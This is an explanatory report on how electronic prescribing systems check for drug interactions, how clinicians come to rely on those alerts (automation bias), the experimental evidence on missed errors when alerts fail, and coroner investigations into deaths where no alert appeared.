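# Electronic prescribing alerts and missed drug interactions: what happens when clinicians rely on the system's guidance

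## How does prescribing software check for drug interactions, and what does it mean to rely on it?

An electronic prescribing system is software that clinicians use to order medicines. Many of these systems check each order against the patient's record and display an alert if the new medicine could interact dangerously with one the patient already takes. These alerts are a form of decision support, which means software functions that advise clinicians. They catch real errors, but a clinician who gets used to them may stop checking for interactions independently, and then a dangerous combination that produces no alert can reach the patient.

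In the United States, 99% of hospitals and 91% of physicians surveyed reported having a certified electronic health record in 2024, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme. Its interaction rule, set out in *Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE* (2024), requires the software to indicate a dangerous combination automatically before the clinician completes the order. ONC's minimum definition of a health record does not include this check, so the survey figures measure the spread of electronic records more reliably than the spread of interaction alerts. The interaction check is not among the 14 certification requirements that ONC retired in October 2026, according to National Law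 Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

### Two kinds of interaction

A drug interaction occurs when one medicine changes the effect or blood level of another. In some interactions, one medicine blocks the breakdown of the other. The antibiotic clarithromycin, for example, blocks a liver enzyme that breaks down simvastatin, a medicine for high cholesterol. If a patient takes both, simvastatin can build up to several times its intended level, which can destroy muscle and damage the kidneys. Pharmacologists call this a pharmacokinetic interaction.

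In a pharmacodynamic interaction, the drugs' effects add up even if their blood levels don't change. Benzodiazepines (sedatives such as diazepam) and many antihistamines both cause drowsiness, and taking them together causes more of it. MedicalDirector's *Drug-Drug Checking*, a page from the manual of an Australian prescribing program, uses this pair as its example of a combination that calls for caution.

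A doctor can often predict an additive interaction from what each medicine does. When the medicines have unrelated effects, as with an antibiotic for a chest infection and a tablet for cholesterol, the doctor has to remember that the pair can interact, look it up, or rely on the software.

### One order, step by step

Suppose a man takes simvastatin every night, and his doctor orders clarithromycin for a chest infection.

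1. The doctor picks clarithromycin from a list of medicines. A slip of the mouse can select a product with a similar name, and the software then checks the wrong drug.

2. The software turns the choice into a code. At Wan-Fang Hospital in Taipei, whose system appears in *Detection of Potential Drug-Drug Interactions for Outpatients across Hospitals*, the codes come from ATC, an international classification of medicines. A medicine that someone has typed in as free text may have no code, and ONC expects checks only on structured data, so that medicine can escape the check.

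3. The software retrieves the patient's current medicines. HL7, a standards organisation, requires a coded list of them in the draft of its functional model for health records. The list may be incomplete: if another clinic prescribed the simvastatin and nobody recorded it, there is no pair to check. U.S. Pharmacist, a trade magazine, recommends downloading the patient's medication history from an outside source to fill such gaps.

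4. The software pairs the new medicine with each one on the list and looks up every pair in a knowledge base, a list of interactions with severity grades. For a patient on eight medicines, one new order means eight pairs. The knowledge base may lack the pair, or the hospital may be running an old copy. HL7's draft makes a warning about an out-of-date database optional.

5. A filter compares the severity grade of the pair with a threshold. ONC requires that the severity setting be adjustable, but only by designated users or as an administrative function. An administrator who sets the threshold too high removes important alerts along with trivial ones.

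6. If the pair passes the filter, the software displays an alert, in whatever form the developer has chosen. A software fault can stop the alert from appearing.

7. The doctor cancels the order, changes it, or continues. Continuing after an alert has warned against the order is an override, and a doctor in a hurry can override a correct alert.

A soft stop is an alert that the user can dismiss, while a hard stop blocks the order. HL7's draft requires systems to be able to accept an order despite an interaction alert and to let the clinician document the reason for the override, so soft stops are the normal case. Some soft stops take more effort to dismiss than others. MedicalDirector preselects "Proceed" for certain drug pairs. For medicines in the highest risk category for pregnancy, the prescriber must type a confirmation, according to MedicalDirector's *Drug Interaction Checking*.

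ONC's rule requires the software to check for interactions when a drug is ordered, but not to repeat the check when somebody later corrects the medication list. If a nurse adds the missing simvastatin the next morning, a certified system does not have to alert anyone. HL7's draft recommends a notification in that situation but does not require one.

### What the absence of an alert means

When the doctor orders clarithromycin and no alert appears, the screen looks the same whether the order is safe, the knowledge base doesn't list the drug pair, the hospital has turned that alert off, or the check is broken.

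Some lookup tools, in which a user enters medicines and reads a result, at least partly distinguish between the absence of an interaction and the absence of evidence for one. *Prevalence and Severity of Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients with Multiple Sclerosis* describes how MediQ, a Swiss interaction checker, has separate categories for "no danger of interaction" and "lack of evidence". *Unveiling Drug-Drug Interactions in Dental Patients* reports that the academic database DrugBank warns users that the result "No interactions found" does not definitively rule out an interaction. A system that communicates only through alerts cannot give this caution, because it displays nothing when it finds no interaction.

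How often an alert is missing because the drug pair isn't in the knowledge base depends partly on the knowledge base's size, which varies enormously. DrugBank contains over 1.3 million interacting pairs, Stockley's Interaction Checker about 85,000 interactions, and MediQ more than 49,000. The prescribing system at Wan-Fang Hospital used 360 pairs. These counts are not directly comparable (Stockley's and MediQ include interactions with food and alcohol, for instance), and a short list is not necessarily a bad one. To avoid too many alerts, a hospital committee at Wan-Fang considered only the drugs that the hospital used and left out most mild interactions. When no alert appears, though, a doctor cannot tell whether the committee judged the pair harmless or never considered it.

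### Why most alerts can be irrelevant in a system that catches most dangers

Two numbers measure how well a check performs. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous orders that trigger an alert. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that concern a real danger to the patient. A system can have high sensitivity and still have a very low positive predictive value.

Suppose clinicians enter 1,000 orders, 10 of which are dangerous. The system gives an alert for 9 of the dangerous orders and 99 of the 990 safe ones.

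| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Safe orders | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Positive predictive value is 9 out of 108, or about 8%, so eleven alerts in every twelve are irrelevant. The reason is that danger is rare. If $s$ is the sensitivity, $f$ the share of safe orders that trigger an alert, and $p$ the share of all orders that are dangerous, then

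$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

With $p$ at 1%, even a modest $f$ applies to ninety-nine times as many orders as $s$ does.

Prescribing systems check pairs of drugs against a list and, according to *Advancing drug-drug interactions research*, typically ignore the patient's age and organ function. This produces irrelevant alerts, because a pair that endangers a frail patient with failing kidneys triggers the same alert for a healthy adult. Clinicians often override alerts, and seeing many irrelevant ones can make them less attentive to the rest, which researchers call alert fatigue.

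The "No alert" column matters more for reliance. When the check is working, only one of the 892 orders without an alert is dangerous, compared with 1 in 100 orders before any check. A clinician who treats the absence of an alert as a sign of safety is therefore almost always right, and daily experience will reinforce the habit. If the check breaks, all 1,000 orders go through without an alert, including the 10 dangerous ones. The risk for each order is then 1 in 100 again, about nine times what the clinician has come to expect.

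Cutting irrelevant alerts can also make the system miss more dangerous orders. If the hospital raised its severity threshold so that the system gave alerts for 21 safe orders and 7 dangerous ones, positive predictive value would triple to 25%, and clinicians would probably find the system far more tolerable. But the number of dangerous orders without an alert would also triple, from one to three.

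### Automation bias and the errors that follow from it

People show automation bias when they use a system's output, or the absence of output, instead of searching and thinking for themselves. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) adopt an older definition, in which automated cues become a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut.

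Relying too much on the system leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, the clinician misses a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a doctor orders clarithromycin, sees no alert, and signs the order without thinking about the patient's simvastatin. In a commission error, the clinician follows system advice that is wrong. For example, an alert might warn against an antibiotic that is safe for this patient, so the doctor withholds it and the infection goes untreated. Overriding a correct alert is a different failure, because the clinician relied on the system too little.

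The obvious protection is verification, or checking the system's output against another source, such as a drug reference. Clinicians can do this with or without an alert, but it takes time, and saving time is part of the appeal of alerts. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) treats verification as a matter of degree, because some participants in its experiment opened the right reference page and still made the error.

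A clinician who misses an interaction when an alert is missing has made an omission error in this sense only if relying on the software caused the miss. The doctor may never have learned that clarithromycin and simvastatin interact, in which case she would have written the same prescription on paper. Showing that reliance was the cause requires a comparison with what clinicians do when they have no alerts. Lyell and colleagues made this comparison in an experiment and found that medical students missed more errors when an alert failed than when the software offered no alerts at all. The record of a single patient's death cannot provide this comparison. A doctor's statement that she had expected the software to warn her is useful evidence, but she might have missed the interaction without the software too.

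### From the cockpit to the clinic

The concept of automation bias comes from aviation. Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, credits the term to a 1999 paper by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, but it already appears in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, a 1996 paper by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues from NASA's Ames Research Center. By then, flight computers did much of the navigation and fault diagnosis. The NASA group wanted to know how this affected the crew's vigilance, and in *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly scenarios in which they could make both omission and commission errors.

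*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a simpler experiment that shows the effect most clearly. In it, 80 undergraduates performed a simulated flight task. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that prompted them when something needed a response. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could make mistakes and that the instruments were always accurate.

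The task contained 100 events, and the aid was designed to give no prompt for six of them. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it. In six other events, the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions. The group with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. These students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when the true figure was 94%.

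The size of that effect does not apply to prescribing. Students without the aid missed almost nothing because they could plainly see when a gauge was in the red zone. A prescriber without alerts has to know about an interaction or look it up, and will miss many.

Most of the research that followed was on aviation and process control, the supervision of industrial plants. In medicine, an early sign of the effect came from a 1999 study by Friedman and colleagues, described by Goddard, of two computer programs that suggested diagnoses. The programs led doctors to add the correct diagnosis to their list in 12% of cases and to drop a correct one in 6%. A few later studies found omission errors among readers of mammograms who used software to detect cancers, and commission errors among doctors who accepted a computer's misreading of a heart tracing. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed the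 literature across all fields in *Automation bias*, and 74 of 13,821 papers met their criteria.

In her own experiment on prescribing, Goddard gave 26 British general practitioners simulated cases and let them revise their prescriptions after seeing computer advice, 30% of which was wrong. Some replaced a correct prescription with an incorrect one. That software recommended a treatment, whereas most prescribing systems alert clinicians only when they detect a problem. Lyell and colleagues' 2017 experiment with medical students was the first to test for automation bias with prescribing alerts.

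## Do prescribers miss more when an alert fails than when there are no alerts at all?

Medical students miss more dangerous orders when an alert fails than when they have no alerts. In a 2017 experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students missed 49% of dangerous orders when they worked without alerts, and 78% when they had alerts but the one they needed did not appear. Nobody appears to have repeated this comparison with practising clinicians. The evidence about clinicians comes from experiments with other kinds of computer advice and from what prescribers report about themselves.

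### How the experiment worked

The 120 participants were medical students in the final two years of their degrees at Australian universities and would soon be junior doctors. Just over half rated their knowledge of medicines as fair, and only seven had any training in electronic prescribing.

Each student worked through nine scenarios on a simulated prescribing system. Each scenario gave a short patient history and a list of three or eight medicines to order, as a junior doctor might when admitting a patient to hospital. One medicine on each list was dangerous for that patient because it interacted with another drug, was unsuitable, had the wrong dose, or duplicated another treatment. A clinical pharmacist graded one of the nine errors as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. The students had to order everything except the medicines they believed to be errors.

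The software came in three versions, and each student did three scenarios with each of them.

- With no decision support, the software checked nothing. The students knew this, and the researchers advised them to use a drug reference to find errors.
- With correct support, an alert appeared for the dangerous order and for nothing else.
- With incorrect support, no alert appeared for the dangerous order, and a false alert appeared for a safe one.

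The researchers randomised which scenarios went with which version, so differences in difficulty between the scenarios should roughly cancel out.

The drug reference was the Australian Medicines Handbook, which students could open from the order screen or from the alert itself. Two researchers, one a pharmacist, checked that it contained enough information to identify every error. The team told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should "always double check with the inbuilt drug information reference". If an alert and the reference disagreed, the students were to trust the reference. These conditions were unusually good for catching a software failure, because few hospital doctors are warned about faulty alerts just before they start prescribing.

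### What the students missed

| | No support | Correct support | Incorrect support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios analysed | 324 | 338 | 356 |
| Missed the dangerous order (omission error) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe medicine (commission error) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |
| Drug interactions missed (number) | 28 | 7 | 60 |

Correct alerts prevented about five in six of the misses that students made without alerts. But when the alert failed, the miss rate was 28.7 percentage points higher than with no alerts, a relative increase of nearly 60%.

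Lyell and colleagues do not report how many of the analysed scenarios contained a drug interaction, so the interaction counts cannot be turned into miss rates. The counts can still be compared roughly, because randomisation should have spread the interaction scenarios evenly. Students missed about 9 interactions per 100 scenarios without support and about twice as many, 17 per 100, when the alert failed. Missed dose errors rose much less, from 17 to 20 per 100. The interaction figures can only reflect a handful of drug pairs, though, because the study's nine errors were spread over four categories.

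The false alerts had an even larger effect. Students withheld the safe medicine in 64.3% of the scenarios with incorrect support, although the reference contradicted the alert.

Even when the software gave correct alerts, the students missed 8.3% of errors because they saw the alerts and overrode them. Their reasons often had nothing to do with the danger, such as the condition they were treating ("vomiting") or the fact that the patient already took the medicine. Students who overrode false alerts often had a better reason, namely that they had checked the reference and found no such problem. So some students had trouble recognising when the software was right as well as when it was wrong.

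### Interruptions and longer lists made no difference

In one of the three scenarios with each version, a new task interrupted the student while they were reading drug information. It required finding three pieces of information and calculating a dose. Another scenario had eight medicines instead of three and more clinical details to weigh. Neither change affected how often students missed an error after a failed alert. The miss rate was 79.2% in the short scenarios, 79.3% in the interrupted ones and 75.0% in the long ones.

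A busy ward could still make a difference. After the interruption, students had plenty of time and could see their half-finished orders on the screen, which helped them pick up where they had left off. The longer lists may also have been too easy to matter. Students without support missed 48.3% of errors in the long scenarios, only slightly more than the 45.8% they missed in the short ones.

The interrupted scenarios also have a statistical problem, because the researchers excluded cases in which the interruption never started. They excluded 36 cases without support but only 4 with incorrect support. The interruption appeared while students were reading drug information, so the excluded students had probably not opened the reference and may have been the ones most likely to miss the error. The result still holds without any of the interrupted scenarios. The miss rates are then 47.1% with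 no support, 8.3% with correct support and 77.1% with incorrect support.

### How often do alerts have to work?

If alerts prevent misses when they work and cause extra ones when they fail, their overall value depends on how often they work. Lyell and colleagues do not calculate a break-even point, but their three miss rates are enough for a rough one. Let $s$ again be the system's sensitivity. Then

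$$\text{expected misses (\%)} = 8.3\,s + 77.8\,(1-s).$$

Setting this equal to the 49.1% that students missed without support gives

$$s = \frac{77.8 - 49.1}{77.8 - 8.3} \approx 0.41.$$

On these figures, alerts do more harm than good unless the system catches more than about 41% of dangerous orders. The table shows what happens to 1,000 dangerous orders at different levels of sensitivity.

| Sensitivity | Missed despite an alert | Missed with no alert | Total missed |
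|---|---|---|---|
| No alert system | – | 491 | 491 |
| 20% | 17 | 622 | 639 |
| 50% | 42 | 389 | 431 |
| 75% | 62 | 195 | 257 |
| 90% | 75 | 78 | 153 |
| 99% | 82 | 8 | 90 |

When the system flags 90% of dangerous orders, prescribers miss about 15% of all dangerous orders, compared with 49% when they work without alerts. Half of those misses come from the 10% that the system doesn't flag. If the system stopped producing alerts and prescribers kept relying on it, they would miss 778 of every 1,000 dangerous orders, which is five times as many as before the failure and 287 more than if they had never had alerts.

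The calculation assumes that dangerous orders without an alert are no harder to spot than those with one. They may well be harder, because a rare interaction is more likely to be missing from both the knowledge base and the doctor's memory. The calculation also leaves out the harm done when false alerts lead clinicians to withhold safe medicines.

A more doubtful assumption is that people rely on the software equally, however good it is. In the experiment, the alert for the dangerous order failed in half of the scenarios that had decision support. Doctors who use a better system will probably trust it more. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, a medication-safety column from 2016, reports that people question automation less once it seems to be right at least 70% of the time. The miss rate after a failed alert could therefore be higher than 77.8% in a system that rarely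 fails. But even if prescribers missed every dangerous order the system failed to flag, the break-even point would rise only to about 56%, and a system with 90% sensitivity would still cut misses to 175 in 1,000.

The result depends much more on how people respond to correct alerts. The students overrode few of them. If hospital doctors dismissed half of all correct alerts and went ahead with the dangerous order, they would miss at least 500 in 1,000 however sensitive the system was, no better than the students did with no alerts. Some overrides are harmless, since a doctor can accept an interaction and monitor the patient closely, but even a highly sensitive system can be of little use if its users have stopped reading the alerts.

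### Why the students missed the errors

The simplest explanation is that students with alerts stopped looking things up. The simulated system logged each time a student opened a page of the drug reference, and *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* analyses those logs for the scenarios without interruptions. Students opened the page for the dangerous medicine in 47.1% of scenarios without support, 44.2% of those with correct support, and only 15.4% of those where the alert failed.

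Looking things up does not account for everything, though. Each version of the software had 240 uninterrupted scenarios, and the percentages in the paper yield these counts for two of the versions:

| | No support | Alert failed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the page and caught the error | 73 | 20 |
| Opened the page and missed the error | 40 | 17 |
| Did not open the page and caught the error | 54 | 35 |
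| Did not open the page and missed the error | 73 | 168 |

Students caught 72 fewer errors when the alert failed than when they had no support. Catches made with the page open fell by 53, and catches made without it fell by 19, even though many more students were working without the page when the alert failed. Catches made without the page must have depended mainly on what the students already knew, or on noticing something odd in the patient's history. Students who had alerts therefore seem to have thought less about the orders as well as looked up less.

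The second row of the table shows that some students opened the page that described the danger and ordered the medicine anyway. When the alert failed, 46% of the students who opened the right page still missed the error. Researchers call this "looking but not seeing", and had already found it in experiments with people supervising automated systems. One proposed explanation is that people who rely on automation give less thought to the information they use to check it, so they read the page without taking it in.

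That may be true, but the prescribing data are weak evidence for it. Students with no software to rely on also missed 35% of the errors after opening the right page. The 46% figure comes from only 37 cases, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Many of these misses may have happened simply because inexperienced prescribers misread long reference pages. Either way, a log of opened pages overstates how much checking people have done.

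Reading time followed the same pattern as the page counts. In scenarios where students opened at least one page, they spent 34% of their time on the reference when they had no support, 27% with incorrect support and 18% with correct support, according to *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*. Students who missed the dangerous order spent 24.7% of their time reading, slightly less than the 28.4% spent by those who caught it. These figures exclude about a fifth of the relevant scenarios, mostly because a software fault lost the timings.

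The same paper summarises a 2018 analysis by Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera of the students' cognitive load, the mental effort the task demanded. Students who missed errors reported a lower load than those who caught them, although one might expect people to rely on alerts more when they are overloaded. The students who missed errors seem to have made less effort, which fits the idea that people use alerts as a shortcut whenever one is available. The researchers found no such difference for commission errors and have no explanation for that.

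The researchers randomised the versions of the software, so the alerts probably caused the drop in looking things up. But they did not randomise who opened the reference, and careful or knowledgeable students may have been more likely both to open it and to catch the error. If so, making everyone open it would help less than the raw figures suggest. Similarly, low mental effort may be a result of missing the error rather than a cause, because students who spot a problem then have to work out what to do about it. The 2017, 2018 and 2019 papers all draw on the same 120 students, so the later two can help explain the original result but cannot count as replications of it.

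### Did the missing alert cause the misses, or did the false one?

The experiment's most serious weakness is that every scenario with a missing alert also had a false alert for another medicine. A student who dealt with the false alert may have thought the patient's problem was solved and stopped searching. Each scenario contained exactly one real error, so anyone who noticed the pattern had even more reason to stop. Some of the rise from 49% to 78% may therefore have come from the distraction of the false alert, not from students trusting that no alert meant no error, and the design can't separate the two effects.

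This matters because many failures in hospitals produce no false alert. If the whole interaction check breaks, for example, the doctor sees no alerts. An experiment with a fourth version of the software, which showed no alert for the dangerous order or any other, would measure the effect of a missing alert alone. Until someone runs one, the best evidence comes from outside medicine. In Skitka's flight task, missing prompts and wrong instructions came in separate events, and participants with the aid still made more omission errors. A false alarm is evidently not necessary for omission errors in general, but how much it contributes to them in prescribing is unknown. Real systems produce many irrelevant alerts, so a doctor will sometimes face both failures in the same patient, as the students did.

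A smaller problem is that, in the scenarios without support, the researchers reminded students to use the reference to find errors. All the students had already heard that they should always double-check, but the reminder may have prompted some extra checking. Doctors in a hospital without alerts get no such reminder, so they might do worse than the students' 49%, and a failed alert might do less harm than the experiment suggests.

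The task was also a simulation, so no patient could come to harm. That may have made the students less careful, which could explain why they missed so many errors overall. It is a weaker explanation for why they missed more with a failed alert than with no alerts, because no patient was at risk with any of the three versions of the software. The students had no time limit and no other work to do, which probably made checking the reference easier than it would be on a ward.

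The students' inexperience could have pushed the result in either direction. The researchers told them that the software was still in development and could be wrong, which gave them more reason for doubt than a doctor who has used the same system for five years without noticing a failure. But that doctor also knows more about medicines than a student does, and may not need an alert to recognise a dangerous combination.

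### Does experience protect prescribers?

The 26 general practitioners in Goddard's experiment had an average of 16 years of clinical experience, and each worked through 20 cases. Overall, the computer's advice raised the share of correct prescriptions from 50.4% to 58.3%. The doctors corrected 68 wrong prescriptions after seeing it. They also replaced 27 correct prescriptions with wrong ones, and 15 of them did this at least once.

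Those 27 harmful changes were 17% of the 156 cases in which the advice was wrong. That percentage understates the risk, because the 156 cases include some in which the doctor's first prescription was already wrong. If the doctors were right at first in about half of those cases, as they were overall, wrong advice led them to change roughly a third of their correct prescriptions to incorrect ones.

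More experienced doctors changed their answers less often. They also seemed to make fewer harmful changes, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant. Four doctors described the software as unreliable, but two of them still replaced at least one correct prescription with a wrong one. The sample may not be typical of British general practitioners, because fewer than 5% of the people Goddard emailed took part.

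Goddard's design cannot show whether doctors miss problems when an alert fails. She made the doctors decide for themselves before they saw any advice, but an omission error happens when someone skips that step because they expect the software to do it. Her results do show that experienced prescribers can follow bad advice even after working out the right answer.

A study of radiologists compares levels of experience more clearly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, all groups rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, the figure fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience evidently helped, but even the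 most experienced group got most of these cases wrong. The drop is measured against correct suggestions, so it exaggerates the harm relative to having no software. Reading a mammogram is also very different from remembering whether two drugs interact.

Experience may matter more for interactions than for other prescribing errors. AHRQ PSNet (2023), a patient-safety site run by a US government agency, summarises a study by Kalfsvel and colleagues of doctors who used decision support. Doctors still in training made more errors than consultants with at least ten years of experience, and were more likely to make errors involving drug interactions. The consultants may have relied less on the software, or they may have known more interactions. Because both groups had decision support, comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

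### The nearest experiments with practising clinicians

*Making electronic prescribing alerts more effective* (Scott, Shah and colleagues, 2011) comes close to the right test. In this experiment, 24 junior doctors each did 30 simulated prescribing tasks. For some tasks they saw a modal alert, which blocks further work until the user responds, and for others they saw a non-blocking alert or no alert. The doctors made far fewer errors with modal alerts. This confirms that practising doctors miss problems when an alert is absent, but they might have missed just as many if they had never had an alert system. Detecting reliance would have required another group of doctors who knew from the start that the software would not check their orders.

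A more recent randomised trial, *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, did include a condition without help. Pharmacists checked medicines in images, with or without advice from an AI model. When the model did not show its uncertainty, they were less accurate with bad advice than with no advice. However, the researchers used different images for the condition without help and showed them in a fixed order, so the images could account for some of the difference. The task, verifying a medicine before it goes to a patient, also does not involve searching for interactions.

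Together, these experiments make it likely that practising clinicians rely on software much as the students did, though probably less heavily. They do not provide a miss rate that could replace the students' 78% in the break-even calculation.

### What working prescribers report

In *A qualitative study of prescribing errors among multi-professional prescribers*, Alshahrani, Marriott and Cox (2020) interviewed ten doctors, seven pharmacists and six nurses who prescribed at a large hospital in the English Midlands. The hospital's system checked for drug interactions and other dangers. Participants said they expected the system to prevent errors, and they felt that this expectation made them complacent.

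Yet prescribers in the same interviews described dismissing alerts without thinking. One junior doctor said that after a while "you just keep clicking the warning off". A doctor can ignore most alerts and still assume that a really dangerous order would produce one she would notice. Having both habits is worse than having either alone, because she then gives little attention to an order whether or not an alert appears.

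Interviews like these show that some prescribers recognise overreliance in themselves, but not how common it is. The participants were volunteers, and the paper does not report how many described becoming complacent, though it does report that 18 of the 23 mentioned picking the wrong item from a list on the screen.

In an earlier study, *Types of Unintended Consequences Related to Computerized Provider Order Entry*, Campbell, Sittig and colleagues (2006) gathered examples of unwanted effects from five sites where clinicians ordered treatment by computer. Overdependence on technology was the least frequent of the nine kinds they identified. It may have been undercounted, though, because these counts depend on somebody noticing the problem. A doctor who misses an interaction because no alert appeared may never discover the mistake, whereas one who picks the wrong drug from a list often will.

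## What has happened to patients when no alert appeared?

Official investigations in England and Australia have established that several patients died after prescribing software gave no alert for a dangerous combination of medicines. It is much harder to tell whether the clinicians were relying on an alert, and the published findings rarely address this.

In England and Wales, a coroner who believes that action could prevent similar deaths must send a prevention of future deaths report to the organisations that could act. They have 56 days to reply, and the judiciary publishes some of the replies. For two recent deaths, readers can compare the coroner's account with those of the organisations involved.

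### Three medicines and four years without an alert

Chloe Burgess died at home in Southampton in September 2023. She had a fast heartbeat and left bundle branch block, which delays the electrical signal to the left side of the heart. For four years she had taken ivabradine, which slows the heart, with the antidepressants amitriptyline and paroxetine.

In *Chloe Burgess*, the coroner, Walker (2025), found that the medicines had probably interacted to raise the level of amitriptyline in her blood. The raised level, together with the heart medicine and an episode of sleep apnoea (pauses in breathing during sleep), caused a fatal disturbance of her heart rhythm. The people treating her did not fully appreciate the danger. Walker also heard evidence that the combination does not trigger an alert in the software that general practices and pharmacists use.

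Paroxetine blocks a liver enzyme that breaks down amitriptyline, so amitriptyline builds up. Amitriptyline can lengthen the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover electrically during each beat. If recovery takes too long, the heart can develop a chaotic rhythm. A slow heartbeat makes this more likely, and ivabradine slows the heart.

Pharmacologists have long recognised the effect of paroxetine on amitriptyline, but ivabradine's part in the death is less certain. Specialists consulted by the Royal College of Physicians (2025) before it replied to Walker called the added risk from ivabradine theoretical. They knew of no evidence that ivabradine raises amitriptyline levels, since a different enzyme breaks ivabradine down. But they cited research suggesting that ivabradine may itself lengthen the QT interval.

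The College also pointed out that published references already described parts of the danger. The British National Formulary, the standard reference for British prescribers, lists the interaction between paroxetine and amitriptyline. It lists neither drug as interacting with ivabradine, though it advises caution when giving ivabradine to patients with a conduction fault like Burgess's. Stockley's Drug Interactions, a more detailed reference, recommends, on theoretical grounds, adjusting the dose or monitoring the patient closely when amitriptyline is given with ivabradine. A doctor would have had to put these entries together to see the whole risk.

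If the national formulary lists an interaction between paroxetine and amitriptyline, software based on it could have given an alert for that pair. Perhaps the practice's software used a different knowledge base, or filtered the pair out because of its severity grade. Or perhaps an alert for the pair did appear years earlier and a doctor dismissed it. That would make the case quite different, and the published documents do not rule it out. Walker wrote only that the combination of all three drugs triggers no alert. Cegedim Healthcare Solutions' *Potential Dangers of Co-prescribing Amitriptyline, Paroxetine and Ivabradine*, a notice from a supplier of software to general practices, also describes the missing alert as one for all three drugs.

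### Why checking pairs can miss a danger from three drugs

A conventional interaction check looks up each pair of medicines separately. A patient on $n$ medicines has $n(n-1)/2$ pairs and $n(n-1)(n-2)/6$ trios, so three medicines make three pairs and one trio, while eight make 28 pairs and 56 trios. A knowledge base covering 1,000 medicines would have about 500,000 pairs and 166 million trios to assess. Few patients will take any particular trio, so there is little evidence about most trios.

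Grades for pairs of drugs cannot simply replace the missing grade for a trio. Whoever grades amitriptyline with ivabradine will normally assume an ordinary level of amitriptyline in the blood, which is wrong for a patient who also takes paroxetine. The filter makes the problem worse because it compares each pair with the severity threshold separately. If a practice displays only alerts graded severe, neither of two moderate interactions that make each other worse will trigger an alert.

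The College said the Royal Pharmaceutical Society, which jointly publishes the national formulary, had advised that the book includes interactions that change drug levels but cannot include every theoretical combined effect. The College told Walker that prescribers should use recognised reference materials and not rely on software. That advice would have helped only partly here, because a doctor who opened the formulary would have found the warning about paroxetine and amitriptyline and the caution about ivabradine, but nothing connecting ivabradine with either antidepressant. She would also have known that the patient had taken all three drugs for years without apparent harm.

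Software can also fail to warn about an interaction between just two drugs. Susan Gladstone, from Hertfordshire, had taken the blood thinner warfarin for years when she was prescribed the painkiller tramadol for back pain in December 2020 and again in January 2021. She died of a bleed in the brain four days after the second prescription. According to Patient Safety Learning's *Coroner advises NHS England to warn prescribers*, the coroner blamed a "generally unknown interaction" between the two drugs. A pair check could have caught it, but the coroner found that nothing had warned the prescribing doctor.

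### The duplicate that five people missed

Paula Hughes, aged 55, went into Queen Elizabeth Hospital in Woolwich, London, on 6 January 2022 with a broken arm. She was prescribed co-codamol, a painkiller that contains codeine and paracetamol (acetaminophen). On 7 January a doctor prescribed paracetamol as well. Staff gave her the two drugs together three or four times before someone deleted the duplicate the next afternoon. Nobody recognised the overdose until the morning of 9 January, when she was in intensive care with acute liver failure. By then she had missed timely treatment with the antidote, acetylcysteine.

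This was a duplication, not a drug interaction, because the danger came from too much of one drug. It is still relevant to missing alerts because software catches duplicates much as it catches interactions, by comparing a new order with the patient's current medicines.

The coroner, Field, found in *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (October 2025) that two doctors, two nurses and a pharmacist had all missed the duplication. All five knew that co-codamol contains paracetamol. The hospital's prescribing system, made by Cerner (now Oracle Health), could check for duplicates, but the trust that runs the hospital had not adopted this check when it introduced the system.

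Field dates Hughes's death to 1 January 2022, five days before the hospital admission, and several of the replies repeat that date. *Disabling prescribing system alerts may have led to hospital paracetamol overdose*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, gives the date of death as 10 January, which fits the sequence of events and is almost certainly correct.

NHS England (2025), which oversees the health service in England, responded. So did the supplier, in Oracle Health's *Response to Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths* (2025), and the hospital, in Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust's *Response to Prevention of Future Death Report* (2025). The three responses differ on why no alert appeared and what should happen next.

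| | Why no alert appeared | View of the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Field | The check was not a standard feature, and the trust did not adopt it | Praised the hard stop that the trust added later, and feared that a change of system would weaken or remove it |
| NHS England | It "assumed" that the feature was not switched on | There was a reasonable likelihood that the alert would have prevented the error |
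| Oracle Health | The check was standard, but hospital trusts had historically chosen not to enable it | Found no defect in the software and saw no need for further development |
| Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust | Did not explain | Now uses a hard stop for prescribers and soft stops for nurses |

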